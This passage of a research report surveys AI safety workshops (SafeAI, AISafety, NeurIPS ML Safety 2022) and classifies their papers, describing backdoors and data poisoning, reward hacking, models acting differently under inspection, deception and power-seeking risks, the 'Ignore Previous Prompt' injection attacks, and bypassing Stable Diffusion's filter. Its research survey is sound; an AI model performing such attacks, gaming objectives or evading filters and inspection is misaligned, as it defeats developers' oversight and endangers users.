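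Safe reinforcement learning was the largest group, with a session of four talks and two related posters. Most of these papers are about keeping a system within safety limits while it learns by trial and error, which is close to what Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration. Safe exploration was the only concrete problem that SafeAI's organisers had left off their list, yet it drew more papers than any of the four they kept.

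The organisers had also cut algorithmic bias, the trolley problem and weaponisation from the parent list of 2018, but all three subjects came back. Two papers dealt with bias or fairness, and Ann-Katrin Reuel and colleagues gave a talk on finding the paths by which autonomous systems reach ethical dilemmas. The organisers themselves invited Bonnie Johnson of the Naval Postgraduate School to speak about AI decision aids in warfare. Authors seem to have treated the eighteen topics as examples and submitted work that fit the workshop's name.

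The organisers used invitations to cover topics on which they had few or no papers. No paper's title in 2022 was clearly about certification, but Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center gave a keynote on certifying machine learning in aviation. A 90-minute special session covered system architectures through EnnCore, a project on guaranteeing the safety of neural networks. Dori-Hacohen gave an invited talk on measuring misalignment between agents.

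Similarly, none of the 28 accepted titles that Pedroza and colleagues listed for 2023 mentions AGI, although Stuart Russell, Song-Chun Zhu and Mark Nitzberg held a panel that year on "Artificial General Intelligence and AI Alignment". Counting panels and invited talks would considerably overstate alignment's popularity with authors.

Three organisers, Xiaowei Huang, Gabriel Pedroza and Huáscar Espinoza, each co-wrote one of the 28 contributions in 2022. Espinoza's was the poster on human-in-the-loop learning for safe exploration, the only clear match for the topic that includes scalable oversight. It fits only the human-in-the-loop half of that topic, so no paper covered scalable oversight in the narrower sense.

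The 2023 titles are a reason not to read too much into a topic's absence in a single year. No 2022 title clearly matched reward hacking or training corruption, but in 2023 three titles dealt with backdoors or poisoned training data, and two more with learning or checking reward functions. Nine of the 28 titles in 2023 concerned attacks, and four included the word "assurance". Side effects and any sign of corrigibility disappeared from the titles that year.

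A backdoor is planted through the training data and makes a model misbehave when a hidden trigger appears. The best paper at the first SafeAI, by Bryant Chen and colleagues at IBM Research, was about detecting backdoors. Such papers fit "training corruption" well, but they belong to computer security, where people would have worked on backdoors even without a list of alignment problems. The topic therefore spans alignment and security research, and most of the papers it attracted were on security.

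### What the work looked like

Side effects are the best represented of the four concrete problems on SafeAI's list. The first session of 2019 included a paper on them by Sandhya Saisubramanian and Shlomo Zilberstein, according to dblp's *SafeAI@AAAI 2019*. Espinoza and colleagues listed a talk and a poster on the subject for 2021, and Saisubramanian returned that year as an invited speaker.

The 2021 talk, by David Lindner, Kyle Matoba and Alexander Meulemans, took up the kind of penalty that Amodei and colleagues had sketched, under the name "impact regulariser". In simplified form the system maximises

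$$R(s_t, a_t) - \lambda\, d(s_t, b_t),$$

where $R$ is the reward for the task, $b_t$ is a baseline state to compare the world with, $d$ measures how far the present state $s_t$ has moved from that baseline, and $\lambda$ sets how much the difference matters.

The designer has to choose all three parts of the penalty, and each choice can go wrong. With the do-nothing baseline that Amodei and colleagues had considered, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt might then put it back, because the vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, and the penalty favours that outcome. If $\lambda$ is too large, the robot does nothing useful, and if it is too small, the penalty has no effect. Lindner and his co-authors continued the 2016 paper's work directly by going through these choices and separating the difficulties that existing methods had dealt with from those still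 open. They did not offer a new algorithm.

The 2021 poster was experimental. John Burden, José Hernández-Orallo and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh measured side effects in SafeLife, a game-like environment built to test for them, and compared them with other measures of how the agents behaved. Two of the three were SafeAI organisers, which makes the poster less interesting than similar work by outsiders.

In 2022 Ashton approached side effects through law. He argued that AI researchers used the term too loosely, because calling an outcome a side effect requires knowing what the system was for and how it caused the outcome. He proposed mapping the causes in a graph and then applying criminal law's grades of culpability, which distinguish, for example, intended harm from harm that someone knowingly risked. Side effects were a named problem on Amodei and colleagues' agenda, but Ashton's tools and questions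 came from law, which they had mostly set aside.

The best paper of 2022, by He, León and Belardinelli, addressed a problem that the call did not mention. It studied shielding, in which a separate component checks the action a learning system is about to take and blocks it if it looks unsafe. Earlier shields generally needed a person to write a model of the environment first, which is impractical when the system's input is camera images. In this version, the system predicts where an action would lead using the model it has already learned, and the shield blocks the action if the predicted outcome breaks a formal safety rule. The experiments showed fewer violations, but the protection depends on the accuracy of the learned model, which is likely to be poor early in training.

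### The 2023 merger and what came after

In 2023, AISafety merged its programme with that of Safe RL, an IJCAI workshop on safe reinforcement learning that had first met in 2022. Safe RL's organisers wrote in *AI Safety*, a notice on their website, that both committees expected "a more compelling programme" from a joint meeting. The workshops shared a schedule but kept separate committees, deadlines and reviewing.

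Safe RL also kept its own call for extended abstracts, which listed safe exploration as a topic. The merger thus added safe exploration, the concrete problem missing from AISafety's list, to the programme without changing that list. The organisers planned two invited speakers and four contributed speakers for Safe RL's part of the workshop (*2nd Safe Reinforcement Learning Workshop @ IJCAI 2023*, 2023).

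Very little of this reached the proceedings. CEUR Workshop Proceedings' *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Safe Reinforcement Learning 2023* (2023) has a session called "Safe RL", but dblp's *AISafety/SafeRL@IJCAI 2023* lists only one paper in it, by Ruoqi Zhang and Jens Sjölund. A second paper on reinforcement learning, about shielding, is in the session on adversarial attacks. The Safe RL workshop made publication with CEUR optional and required papers published there to be original and not under submission elsewhere, so people planning a conference paper had good reason to decline. More reinforcement learning work was probably presented than the volume shows.

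By 2024 AISafety was meeting under its own name again, and none of the four Safe RL organisers helped write the preface. Pedroza and colleagues wrote that the 2024 meeting had "a particular focus on Reinforcement Learning techniques", but none of the eight accepted papers has reinforcement learning in its title. The editors had also added a question on safeguarding generative AI and large language models. Two accepted papers related to that topic, one on detecting unusual text with language models and another on detecting AI-written text. With only eleven submissions, the editors could not have shaped the programme much.

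AISafety 2024 is the latest edition of either series with a known volume, and it is unclear whether either series met in 2025 or 2026. In January 2026, SafeAI's home page, *The AAAI's Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, still advertised the 2023 meeting, with a paper deadline of November 2022. The series may have ended. But the page also still listed the 2023 programme as forthcoming, long after the meeting, so the organisers may just have stopped updating it.

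## How Unsolved Problems in ML Safety became the call for the 2022 NeurIPS workshop

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) divided the field into robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety. Three of its four authors then helped to organise the 2022 NeurIPS workshop under the same headings. SafeAI's organisers, by contrast, had borrowed problem names from an agenda that other people had written.

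Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley, Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI wrote *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Steinhardt and Schulman had also co-written *Concrete Problems* five years earlier, and the new paper was partly a sequel. The four called it a "revised and expanded collection" of problems. It continued themes from 2016 in robustness and parts of alignment, and added material on abilities that appear unexpectedly in large models and on risks from the setting in which people use a model.

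*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* defines machine learning safety research as work to make the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare but very damaging events. The paper's case for starting early rests partly on a report for the US Department of Defense, which estimated that engineers make about 75 per cent of the most critical safety decisions early in a system's development. The paper also argues that competition is unlikely to produce safe systems, citing Boeing's 737 MAX, which was rushed to keep pace with competitors and had two crashes that killed 346 people.

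### The four areas and their problems

Robustness covers rare events and deliberate attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrated rare events with stop signs. A self-driving car may meet one that is tilted or half hidden, or one it should ignore because it is printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Petabytes of driving data had not solved this problem. They wanted benchmarks with more extreme events, including tests for systems that competently do the wrong thing, such as a digital assistant that books a flight to the wrong city.

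On attacks, they thought researchers had concentrated too much on one simplified case. In that case an attacker makes a small change $\delta$ to an input $x$ so that a classifier $f$ no longer gives the correct label $y$:

$$f(x+\delta) \neq y \quad \text{with} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $\|\delta\|_p$ measures the size of the change and $\varepsilon$ is a small limit on it. Real attackers don't have to stay within this limit. A malicious program need not look almost identical to a harmless one, and someone trying to get past a copyright filter can rotate the picture. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore asked for work on attacks that people can see and attacks the defender has not anticipated.

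Monitoring has five problems:

- Anomaly detection: a detector should warn operators when a model meets something unfamiliar or when someone misuses it in a new way. It must also avoid false alarms, because operators who hear too many stop listening. In 2021, detectors for large images still could not reliably recognise unfamiliar random noise as abnormal.
- Calibration: if a well-calibrated model often predicts a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rains on 70 per cent of those occasions. Models tended to be overconfident, and calibration was hardest on data unlike their training data.
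- Honesty: a model should assert only what it believes. Language models invented fluent explanations and gave different ones when asked again.
- Backdoors: a face recognition system might open a gate for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewellery, because an attacker had trained it to. The authors suggested contests between researchers who hide backdoors and researchers who look for them.
- Emergent capabilities: GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, became able to do arithmetic as it grew, although nobody had trained it specifically for that. Developers should scan models for dangerous abilities before release, and allow for the possibility that a model behaves differently under inspection, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

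The alignment problems range from specifying an objective to dealing with its consequences. Objectives are hard to specify because much of what people value is hard to measure. A platform can count clicks and viewing time, so it pursues those and neglects its users' wellbeing. Even well-chosen objectives can be hard to optimise. Short-term and long-term wellbeing often conflict, and a system that improves step by step may get stuck serving the short term.

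An objective is brittle when a system can score well without doing what the designer wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues cited a boat-racing game in which a learning agent earned a high score by going the wrong way, catching fire and ramming other boats. They called this problem "proxy gaming", which in 2016 had been called "reward hacking", and linked it to robustness. If one neural network supplies the score and another is trained to maximise it, the second will search for errors in the first much as an attacker would.

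*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also puts "value clarification" under brittleness, on the grounds that people's ideas of a good objective change. It proposes building systems that can do moral philosophy, perhaps beginning with questions from the philosophy olympiad. The last alignment problem, unintended consequences, is close to the old problem of side effects. One suggested project is to build agents that prefer actions they can undo.

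Systemic safety means using machine learning to protect the setting in which machine learning systems operate. Models run on ordinary software that attackers can break into, so researchers could train other models to detect intruders and repair insecure code. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* called for only clearly defensive work. It also proposed forecasting tools and advisory systems to help political leaders and military command centres make fewer rash decisions in a crisis, but described this idea as speculative. An early version of the paper called the whole area "External Safety".

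Hendrycks and colleagues compared the four areas to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. A system with good objectives might still fail in an unfamiliar situation, or be compromised by someone who hacked the computer it ran on. This gave a workshop organiser a reason to include all four areas in one programme, although their researchers seldom read the same papers.

### The paper and the call side by side

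NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety*, the official page for the meeting, has a one-line definition of each area. So does the paper.

| Area | Hendrycks and colleagues | NeurIPS workshop page |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | "Create models that are resilient to adversaries, unusual situations, and Black Swan events" | "designing systems to be reliable in the face of adversaries and highly unusual situations" |
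| Monitoring | "Detect malicious use, monitor predictions, and discover unexpected model functionality" | "detecting anomalies, malicious use, and discovering unintended model functionality" |
| Alignment | "Build models that represent and safely optimize hard-to-specify human values" | "building models that represent and safely optimize difficult-to-specify human values" |
| Systemic safety | "Use ML to address risks to how ML systems are handled, such as cyberattacks" | Using ML to address "broader risks related to how ML systems are handled"; examples are cyberattacks, cooperation and public servants' decisions |

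The workshop's and the paper's definitions of alignment differ by one word. The workshop's abstract also repeats two parts of the paper's definition of the field, the phrase about making the adoption of machine learning more beneficial and the pairing of "long-term" with "long-tail". The organisers confirmed the source in their announcement, which referred readers to *Unsolved Problems* for an overview of the areas.

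The organisers' only real addition to the definition is cooperation. In 2021, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* said only that using machine learning to help people cooperate "may emerge as a research area". The same passage suggested auditing tools for regulators, which the organisers left out. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) also lists "cooperative AI" under systemic safety, meaning systems that cooperate well with people and with each other, and that can help both escape situations where everyone does badly. The organisers also softened the part about decision-making, replacing the 2021 paper's political leaders and command centres with "public servants".

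Some problems have no fixed place in the scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues treated honesty as a monitoring problem because human overseers need accurate reports from a model, while Hendrycks and Mazeika listed "honest AI" under alignment. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is absent from both sets of one-line definitions, but the organisers listed it under monitoring in their announcement. The number of problems in each area therefore depends partly on which version of the scheme is used.

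### What a mirrored call means when the authors write it

The five organisers were Hendrycks, Carlini, Steinhardt, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind and Dawn Song of Berkeley. Song had already written several papers with Hendrycks and Steinhardt, so Krakovna's involvement is better evidence of interest from outside the paper's circle.

This call's wording is closer to its agenda than the wording of the SafeAI and AISafety calls is to *Concrete Problems*. But Hendrycks, Carlini and Steinhardt were reusing their own categories, so the match shows only that they still favored those categories a year later.

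The same headings appeared elsewhere. *MLSN 8 Mechanistic Interpretability Using Law to Inform AI*, an issue of the ML Safety Newsletter, advertised a course on alignment, monitoring, robustness and systemic safety. An earlier issue had promoted the workshop and recommended the course for learning about the workshop's topics. The newsletter and the workshop's website shared a domain. Much of this probably came from one small group, though seeing the four headings in a paper, a course, a newsletter and a workshop could suggest that a whole field had agreed on them.

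There is some evidence of wider interest from people who had no hand in the paper. The NeurIPS chairs accepted the workshop proposal, though they accepted about three in five that year, and six researchers agreed to give invited talks. Sharon Li spoke on shifts between training data and real use, Bo Li on trustworthy machine learning, Dorsa Sadigh on aligning robots' representations with those of humans, David Krueger on the sources of specification failure, and David Bau on editing a model's knowledge directly. Sam Bowman's talk was called "What's the deal with AI safety?", which suggests that the organisers expected newcomers.

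None of the six titles is about systemic safety. Krueger had his own agenda, a long 2020 survey of research on human existential safety written with Andrew Critch, which Hendrycks and colleagues cited as related work. His presence shows some agreement among people already worried about extreme risks, but not that *Unsolved Problems* had influenced him.

### Two descriptions for two audiences

The abstract on the NeurIPS page presents the workshop as a meeting about how to operate systems safely in the real world, and says that "long-term and long-tail safety risks will grow in importance" as machine learning becomes more capable and widespread. It doesn't mention existential risk, and its ideas would all be familiar to a researcher working on self-driving cars.

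The organisers described the workshop differently on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site where many members regard AI as a threat to human survival. In *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, they called the workshop, to their knowledge, the first at a top machine learning conference "to emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks". They also described the four areas with extreme risks in mind. Monitoring now included tools for understanding the goals of advanced AI systems, and alignment included making agents corrigible and keeping them from pursuing unintended subgoals.

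The claim to be first is plausible if it means the first workshop at a machine learning conference to make existential risk its main subject. A broader claim would be hard to defend, because CSER, which studies existential risk, co-organised SafeAI in 2019, and SafeAI had a poster on the subject in February 2022. But SafeAI's organisers never made existential risk the main subject, and its host conference, AAAI, covers all of AI, so it may not count as a machine learning conference.

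The ML Safety Newsletter defined the areas in words even closer to the paper's, keeping "resilient" and "hard-to-specify", and mentioned "catastrophic or existential risks" only in connection with the prizes.

Organisers often adjust a description to its readers. The announcements were public, and authors had to know about the money to compete for it, so there is no need to suspect concealment. But unless the proposal was much blunter than the published abstract, the chairs approved a workshop on reliability and long-term safety. Their approval is not much evidence that they considered human extinction a normal subject for a machine learning conference.

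### The prizes

The organisers offered $100,000 in prizes, half for the best papers and half for analysis of existential risk. According to *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022*, researchers competing for the second half had to explain adequately how their work related to existential risk from AI, and engage with existing arguments for such risks or strategies for reducing them. The ML Safety Newsletter described this requirement more loosely, as a discussion of how a paper related to reducing catastrophic or existential risk, and gave the submission deadline as 30 September.

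The same issue of the ML Safety Newsletter advertised other prizes that matched problems in *Unsolved Problems*: $50,000 for detecting backdoors, $100,000 for models that recognise moral ambiguity, and $625,000 for forecasting world events. If work on these problems increased after 2021, the prize money is at least as good an explanation as the paper. Their effects are hard to separate, because competition designers need well-described problems and an agenda paper supplies them.

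Neither the announcement nor the newsletter names a sponsor for the workshop's prizes. The newsletter mentions the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the FTX cryptocurrency exchange, only as the host of a separate essay competition. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, supported Hendrycks through a fellowship while he worked on both papers, but that does not show who paid for the prizes.

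### What an analysis of existential risk looks like

Hendrycks and Mazeika published the closest thing to a model answer in June 2022, about three months before the workshop's deadline. Their paper explains how a researcher might connect a technical result to extreme risks. The organisers' announcement did not require authors to follow it, but Hendrycks was one of the organisers, so authors could have consulted it to see what he would find adequate.

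The paper begins with a rough equation from the study of industrial accidents:

$$\text{Risk} = \text{Hazard} \times \text{Exposure} \times \text{Vulnerability}.$$

The multiplication signs mean only that the three factors interact. A chemical company can reduce the risk from a leak by using a less dangerous substance, building the plant far from towns, or giving workers protective clothing. Hendrycks and Mazeika apply the equation to the four areas of safety research. Robustness makes a system less vulnerable, monitoring reduces exposure to hazards, and alignment makes the model less hazardous. Systemic safety can affect all three.

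Hendrycks and Mazeika list eight speculative ways in which advanced AI might cause or contribute to an existential catastrophe. Some involve people misusing AI, as with weapons and persuasive misinformation, or depending on it so much that they gradually lose skills. Others involve the systems' own behaviour, such as deception and power-seeking. An author could choose one and explain how a method would make it less likely, even indirectly. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that accidents in complex systems seldom have a single cause, so making safety features cheaper or changing an organisation's attitude to safety should count as well.

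The most contentious demand in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* concerns what the paper calls the balance between safety and capabilities. A change that makes a model safer often makes it more capable too, and a more capable model may be more dangerous, so the paper calls for researchers to measure both. For example, someone with a new way to detect anomalies should report how well it detects them and whether it also raises the model's ordinary accuracy. If detection improves only because the whole model has improved, the method has done nothing for safety that would not have happened anyway.

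This standard counts against some popular work. Companies were training language models on people's preferences between answers, and many researchers considered this a form of alignment. Hendrycks and Mazeika object that users prefer smarter models, so training on their preferences can amount to making the model generally smarter. They also reject the argument that safety researchers must build more capable systems to study the dangers. They think there are already plenty of neglected problems to work on, and that the rest of the field will advance capabilities without help. That answer is less convincing for problems that appear only in the most capable models, since researchers who wait for others to build those models will have less time to study the problems.

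The practical part of the paper is the "x-risk sheet", a fifteen-item questionnaire. Eight items cover the work's long-term effect, including which hazards it addresses, in what future scenario it could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, and whether competition would discourage companies from using it. Six cover the balance between safety and capabilities, including one where authors name a way their own work might hasten the danger. The last is a space for doubts. Seven items need a written answer and eight are boxes to tick.

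Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for five existing papers. One of these papers introduced a well-known form of adversarial training, in which a network learns from the most damaging small changes an attacker could make to its inputs. Its sheet links the method to existential risk through the brittle objectives described above. A powerful system maximising a flawed objective would search for its flaws as an attacker would, so objectives that resist attack would be safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika concede that the mathematical measure of "small changes" used for images may be irrelevant to objectives. They also ticked the box for competitive pressure, because the method reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs and requires more computation for training.

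The reasoning is sensible, but it relies on an analogy that nobody had tested on the kind of system it describes. It was also written after the research, and an author with a finished robustness paper could have written a similar analysis for the workshop in an afternoon. An analysis of existential risk in an accepted paper is therefore poor evidence of agenda uptake, which requires that the agenda changed the research itself. It is somewhat better evidence of academic legitimacy, because it shows that an author was willing to discuss extinction under their own name at a major conference, although they may have done so for the $50,000.

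The agenda's influence should be easier to detect in the problems that few people were already studying. Hendrycks and Mazeika scored twelve problems from one to three for neglectedness, and called the scores rough estimates.

| Area | Problems, with neglectedness out of three |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness (1) |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection (2), interpretable uncertainty (1), transparency (1), backdoors (2) |
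| Alignment | Honest AI (3), power aversion (3), moral decision-making (3), value clarification (3) |
| Systemic safety | Cyberdefence (3), better decision-making (3), cooperative AI (3) |

By these scores, a workshop whose authors submitted whatever they were working on would receive mostly robustness and monitoring papers. Submissions on power aversion (training agents not to seek power) or value clarification would be harder to explain without some agenda.

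According to the University of Oxford's *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*, Charlie Griffin, Joar Skalse, Lewis Hammond and Alessandro Abate won one of the best-paper awards for "All's Well That Ends Well", on reinforcement learning agents that finish their task without harmful side effects. Their method penalises an agent according to a measure of its distance and impact, and is related to the penalties that Amodei and colleagues had sketched in 2016. The paper fits the alignment section of *Unsolved Problems*, but researchers were already actively studying its subject when that agenda appeared.

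## Which papers the 2022 workshop accepted

NeurIPS lists 133 posters for the workshop, nearly five times as many contributions as SafeAI had that year. Every accepted paper was a poster, and only invited speakers gave talks. Authors presented their posters online in two 45-minute sessions.

The workshop's page doesn't list the number of submissions, so the acceptance rate is unknown. If it was within the 50 to 90 per cent range that McAllister and Gal give for workshops, the organisers received about 150 to 270 papers.

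### The coding rule and the totals

NeurIPS does not sort the posters into the workshop's four areas, so the classification here is this report's own. A poster belongs to the area whose problems, as listed in *Unsolved Problems*, match its main result, regardless of how its authors describe the work. A poster that matches no listed problem belongs to no area, however useful it might be for safety. The main result is taken from the abstract, except for one poster that has only a title on the NeurIPS page.

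Some groups of posters needed a further decision:

- Papers on poisoned training data count as robustness, unless the attacker plants a hidden trigger, in which case they count as monitoring.
- Papers that look for unknown failures in a finished model count as monitoring.
- Papers on learning within safety limits count as alignment, because Hendrycks and colleagues listed obeying constraints and acting cautiously among the ways to avoid unintended consequences.

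A paper's classification is doubtful if a reasonable reader could put it in a different category based on the same abstract. This applies to 42 papers, almost a third of the total. The last column below shows the result of moving each of them to its second-best category.

| Area | Posters | Share | Clear cases only | If all doubtful cases move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 62 | 47% | 43 | 49 (37%) |
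| Monitoring | 32 | 24% | 22 | 37 (28%) |
| Alignment | 24 | 18% | 19 | 26 (20%) |
| Systemic safety | 2 | 2% | 0 | 4 (3%) |
| None | 13 | 10% | 7 | 17 (13%) |
| Total | 133 | | 91 | 133 |

Robustness remains the largest area either way. Monitoring would overtake it only if a reader decided nearly all the doubtful cases against robustness and in favour of monitoring. The combined share of the two areas falls from 71 per cent to 65, a smaller drop than for robustness alone, because many of the doubtful cases could belong to either area. Alignment's share hardly changes. Systemic safety remains very small however the doubtful cases are classified, and neither of its two posters clearly belongs there.

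### Cases that could go either way

"Ignore Previous Prompt", by Fábio Perez and Ian Ribeiro, is the best example of a paper whose label doesn't match its result. They call their tool, PromptInject, an alignment framework, but they report two attacks on GPT-3. In goal hijacking, a user's text makes the model drop the task its developer set and do something else. In prompt leaking, it makes the model reveal the developer's instructions. Perez and Ribeiro found that simple handwritten inputs were enough for both. The poster counts as robustness because its result is about adversaries. Coding it as alignment would change each area's share by less than one percentage point.

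Two posters deal with malware, but the rule puts them in different categories. Yash Jakhotiya and colleagues trained a malware detector and then attacked it, producing a misclassification rate of 23.9 per cent, which their defences halved. Although the subject is cybersecurity, the poster counts as robustness because its result concerns how well a model withstands attack. Hendrycks and colleagues also used malware detectors as an example under adversarial robustness. Sharon Lin, Marc Fyrbiak and Christof Paar reviewed how researchers had evaluated more than 100 malware detection methods between 2018 and 2022. They recommended better-balanced datasets and metrics that don't inflate results under unrealistic conditions. Their poster counts as systemic safety because it is about making machine learning useful for defence, though its advice on distribution shift would also fit robustness.

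The eight posters on poisoned training data are the largest group of doubtful cases. Hendrycks and colleagues discussed poisoning mostly under backdoors, which belong to monitoring, but also under robustness, where they asked for defences for systems that keep learning after release. In one of the eight posters, Jimmy Di and colleagues described an attacker who adds harmful training examples along with others that hide their effect. The attacker later asks the developer to delete the second group, and the harmful examples then take effect. This attack uses no hidden trigger in the input, so it counts as robustness. Moving all eight posters to monitoring would cut the robustness count from 62 to 54 and raise the monitoring count from 32 to 40.

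A method for writing prompts automatically, by Yongchao Zhou and colleagues, is also difficult to classify. They describe prompt writing as part of an "alignment process" and show that their prompts can steer a model towards truthful answers. But their main result is that the prompts matched or beat human-written ones on 19 of 24 language tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted researchers to distinguish such gains in general capability from gains in safety, so this report does not count the poster under any category.

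Aaron Tucker and colleagues studied a problem that fits the agenda of 2016 better than that of 2021. An algorithm chooses repeatedly among several options, but must pay to find out how good each choice was, for instance by asking a person. They proved that over $T$ rounds, with a price $c$ for each answer, the loss compared with always making the best choice must grow at least in proportion to

$$c^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}.$$

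With free feedback, the loss can grow much more slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{T}$. The problem is close to what Amodei and colleagues called scalable oversight. Hendrycks and colleagues have no separate heading for it, so the poster counts under none of theirs, though it could go under alignment.

Some posters don't fit any part of the agenda. Yifan Zhang and colleagues used transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to estimate how a treatment affects different people. Their abstract mentions robustness to shifts in treatment values and a use in auditing language models, wording that would suit the call. But the result is a better statistical estimator, which the agenda doesn't cover.

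The full set of doubtful cases is below.

| Coded as | Could also be | Posters |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Monitoring | 12: eight on poisoned training data; bypassing an image filter; tracing an attacker from one example; "copy/paste" attacks; the poster with only a title, on ensembles |
| Robustness | None | 5: two on unbalanced datasets; two on hardware and software faults; one on behaving alike in training and testing |
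| Robustness | Alignment | 1: "Ignore Previous Prompt" |
| Robustness | Systemic safety | 1: attacks on a malware detector |
| Monitoring | Robustness | 4: two on finding errors in vision models; "lies" in vision-language models; attacks on a way of visualising networks |
| Monitoring | Alignment | 3: gender bias in language models; a definition of deception; negated instructions |
| Monitoring | None | 2: causal understanding in language models; two puzzles about how networks generalise |
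| Monitoring | Systemic safety | 1: cryptographic audits of shared training |
| Alignment | None | 3: two on decisions under long-run constraints; values in shortlisting |
| Alignment | Monitoring | 1: debate as an aid to human judges |
| Alignment | Robustness | 1: language models' ethical judgements |
| Systemic safety | Robustness | 1: the review of malware detection |
| Systemic safety | Monitoring | 1: a game for studying betrayal |
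| None | Alignment | 3: costly feedback; automatic prompts; bias in face identification |
| None | Systemic safety | 2: both on safety engineering methods |
| None | Monitoring | 1: a statistical study of Bayesian neural networks |

### Where the posters fall within each area

The problems in the next table follow the headings of *Unsolved Problems*, except that poisoned training data has its own row and cooperation comes from the workshop's call for papers.

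| Area | Problem | Posters |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Attacks on trained models, and defences | 38 |
| | Poisoned training data | 8 |
| | Distribution shift and unusual conditions | 16 |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection | 12 |
| | Hidden functions and emergent capabilities | 11 |
| | Calibration and uncertainty | 4 |
| | Honesty | 3 |
| | Backdoors and tampering | 2 |
| Alignment | Specifying objectives | 11 |
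| | Unintended consequences | 8 |
| | Proxy gaming | 2 |
| | Value clarification | 2 |
| | Optimising objectives | 1 |
| Systemic safety | Cybersecurity | 1 |
| | Cooperation | 1 |
| | Better decision-making | 0 |

The workshop had 46 posters about some kind of attacker. That is more than a third of the total and almost twice the number on alignment.

### Robustness

Ten of the 38 posters on attacks against trained models clearly go beyond the tiny changes to inputs that Hendrycks and colleagues thought were over-studied. Three of the ten deal with adversarial patches, printed patterns that an attacker can stick on or near an object to make a vision system misread it. One introduces REAP, a benchmark that lets researchers test patches on more than 14,000 real traffic signs under realistic lighting and angles.

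Yihan Wang and colleagues simulated rain and snow with physics software and argued that earlier tests had overstated robustness to weather. Klim Kireev, Bogdan Kulynych and Carmela Troncoso studied tabular data, such as credit records, where an attacker cares about what a change costs and earns and has little reason to keep it invisible.

The best-known example is "Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs", by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues. They trained a program to play against a fixed copy of KataGo, a Go program that can play at the level of top professionals. Their program won more than 99 per cent of games when KataGo chose its moves without looking ahead, and more than half when KataGo searched deeply enough to be nearly superhuman.

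Human amateurs easily beat the adversary, which had not become good at Go. It won against KataGo by getting it to end the game too early, when the score favoured the adversary. The researchers had frozen KataGo, so it could not learn from its defeats, which gave the adversary a large advantage. Even so, the result is a clear case of a system with excellent average performance and a flaw that ordinary opponents had not exposed. In one respect, the paper also fits the agenda better than most neighbouring papers, because the attack is a strange way of playing that anyone watching could see.

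Javier Rando and colleagues attacked the explicit-image filter in Stable Diffusion, an image generator already in public use. The filter came with little documentation of how it worked. They found it easy to get disturbing images past it and, after working out its design, reported that it screened for sexual content but not for violence or gore. The paper could count as monitoring research, since the filter exists to catch misuse.

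Other posters reported discouraging results for defenders. Hendrycks and colleagues had asked for better certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against a defined class of attacks. Piersilvio De Bartolomeis and colleagues found that, on realistic vision tasks, such defences did worse than ordinary ones on accuracy, fairness and even robustness. They attributed this to the loose approximations that make the guarantees possible, and to the fact that the attacks tend to resemble the features the model needs.

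Of the 16 posters on distribution shift and unusual conditions, several concern spurious correlations, where a model has learned to rely on something that merely accompanied the right answer in training. Two deal with datasets in which some classes are rare. One has "long-tailed" in its title, a term the agenda also uses, but a rare category of photograph is very different from a once-in-a-century event. None of the 16 is mainly about the extreme events that Hendrycks and colleagues put first in their section on robustness.

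### Monitoring

Anomaly detection is the largest group in this area, and some researchers in it were unhappy with how the field measured success. The usual test measures how well a detector spots inputs that differ from the training data. Joris Guerin and colleagues argued that an operator instead needs a warning when the model is about to be wrong, because a model may handle an unfamiliar input correctly and get a familiar one wrong. In their experiments, good scores on the usual test could give a false impression of safety, and the test did not identify the monitor that was best at catching errors. That criticism applies to several other posters in the same session, which report their progress on this kind of test.

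The closest match between a suggestion in the agenda and a poster is probably in calibration. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed teaching models to attach reliable confidence levels to free-form answers. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar worked on the difficulty that a language model can word one answer in many ways. A model that alternates between "Paris" and "It's Paris" is not uncertain, though its words vary. Their method groups sampled answers by meaning and then measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups:

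$$H(x) = -\sum_{m} p(m \mid x)\,\log p(m \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the question and $p(m \mid x)$ is the probability of an answer with meaning $m$. A high value means that the model gives answers that really differ. Kuhn and his co-authors called this semantic entropy, and it predicted which answers were correct better than comparable methods did. The match does not show that they took the idea from the agenda.

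The posters on hidden functions and emergent capabilities range from tests of behaviour to attempts to explain a model's internal workings. Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, names the recipient at the end of a sentence in which one of two people gives something to the other. Their explanation involves 28 attention heads, the components that move information between words, which they sorted into seven classes by function. They tested whether the explanation reproduced the model's behaviour, whether it left anything out and whether every part was needed. The tests mostly supported it but also exposed gaps. The task is very simple, and the model was small even in 2022.

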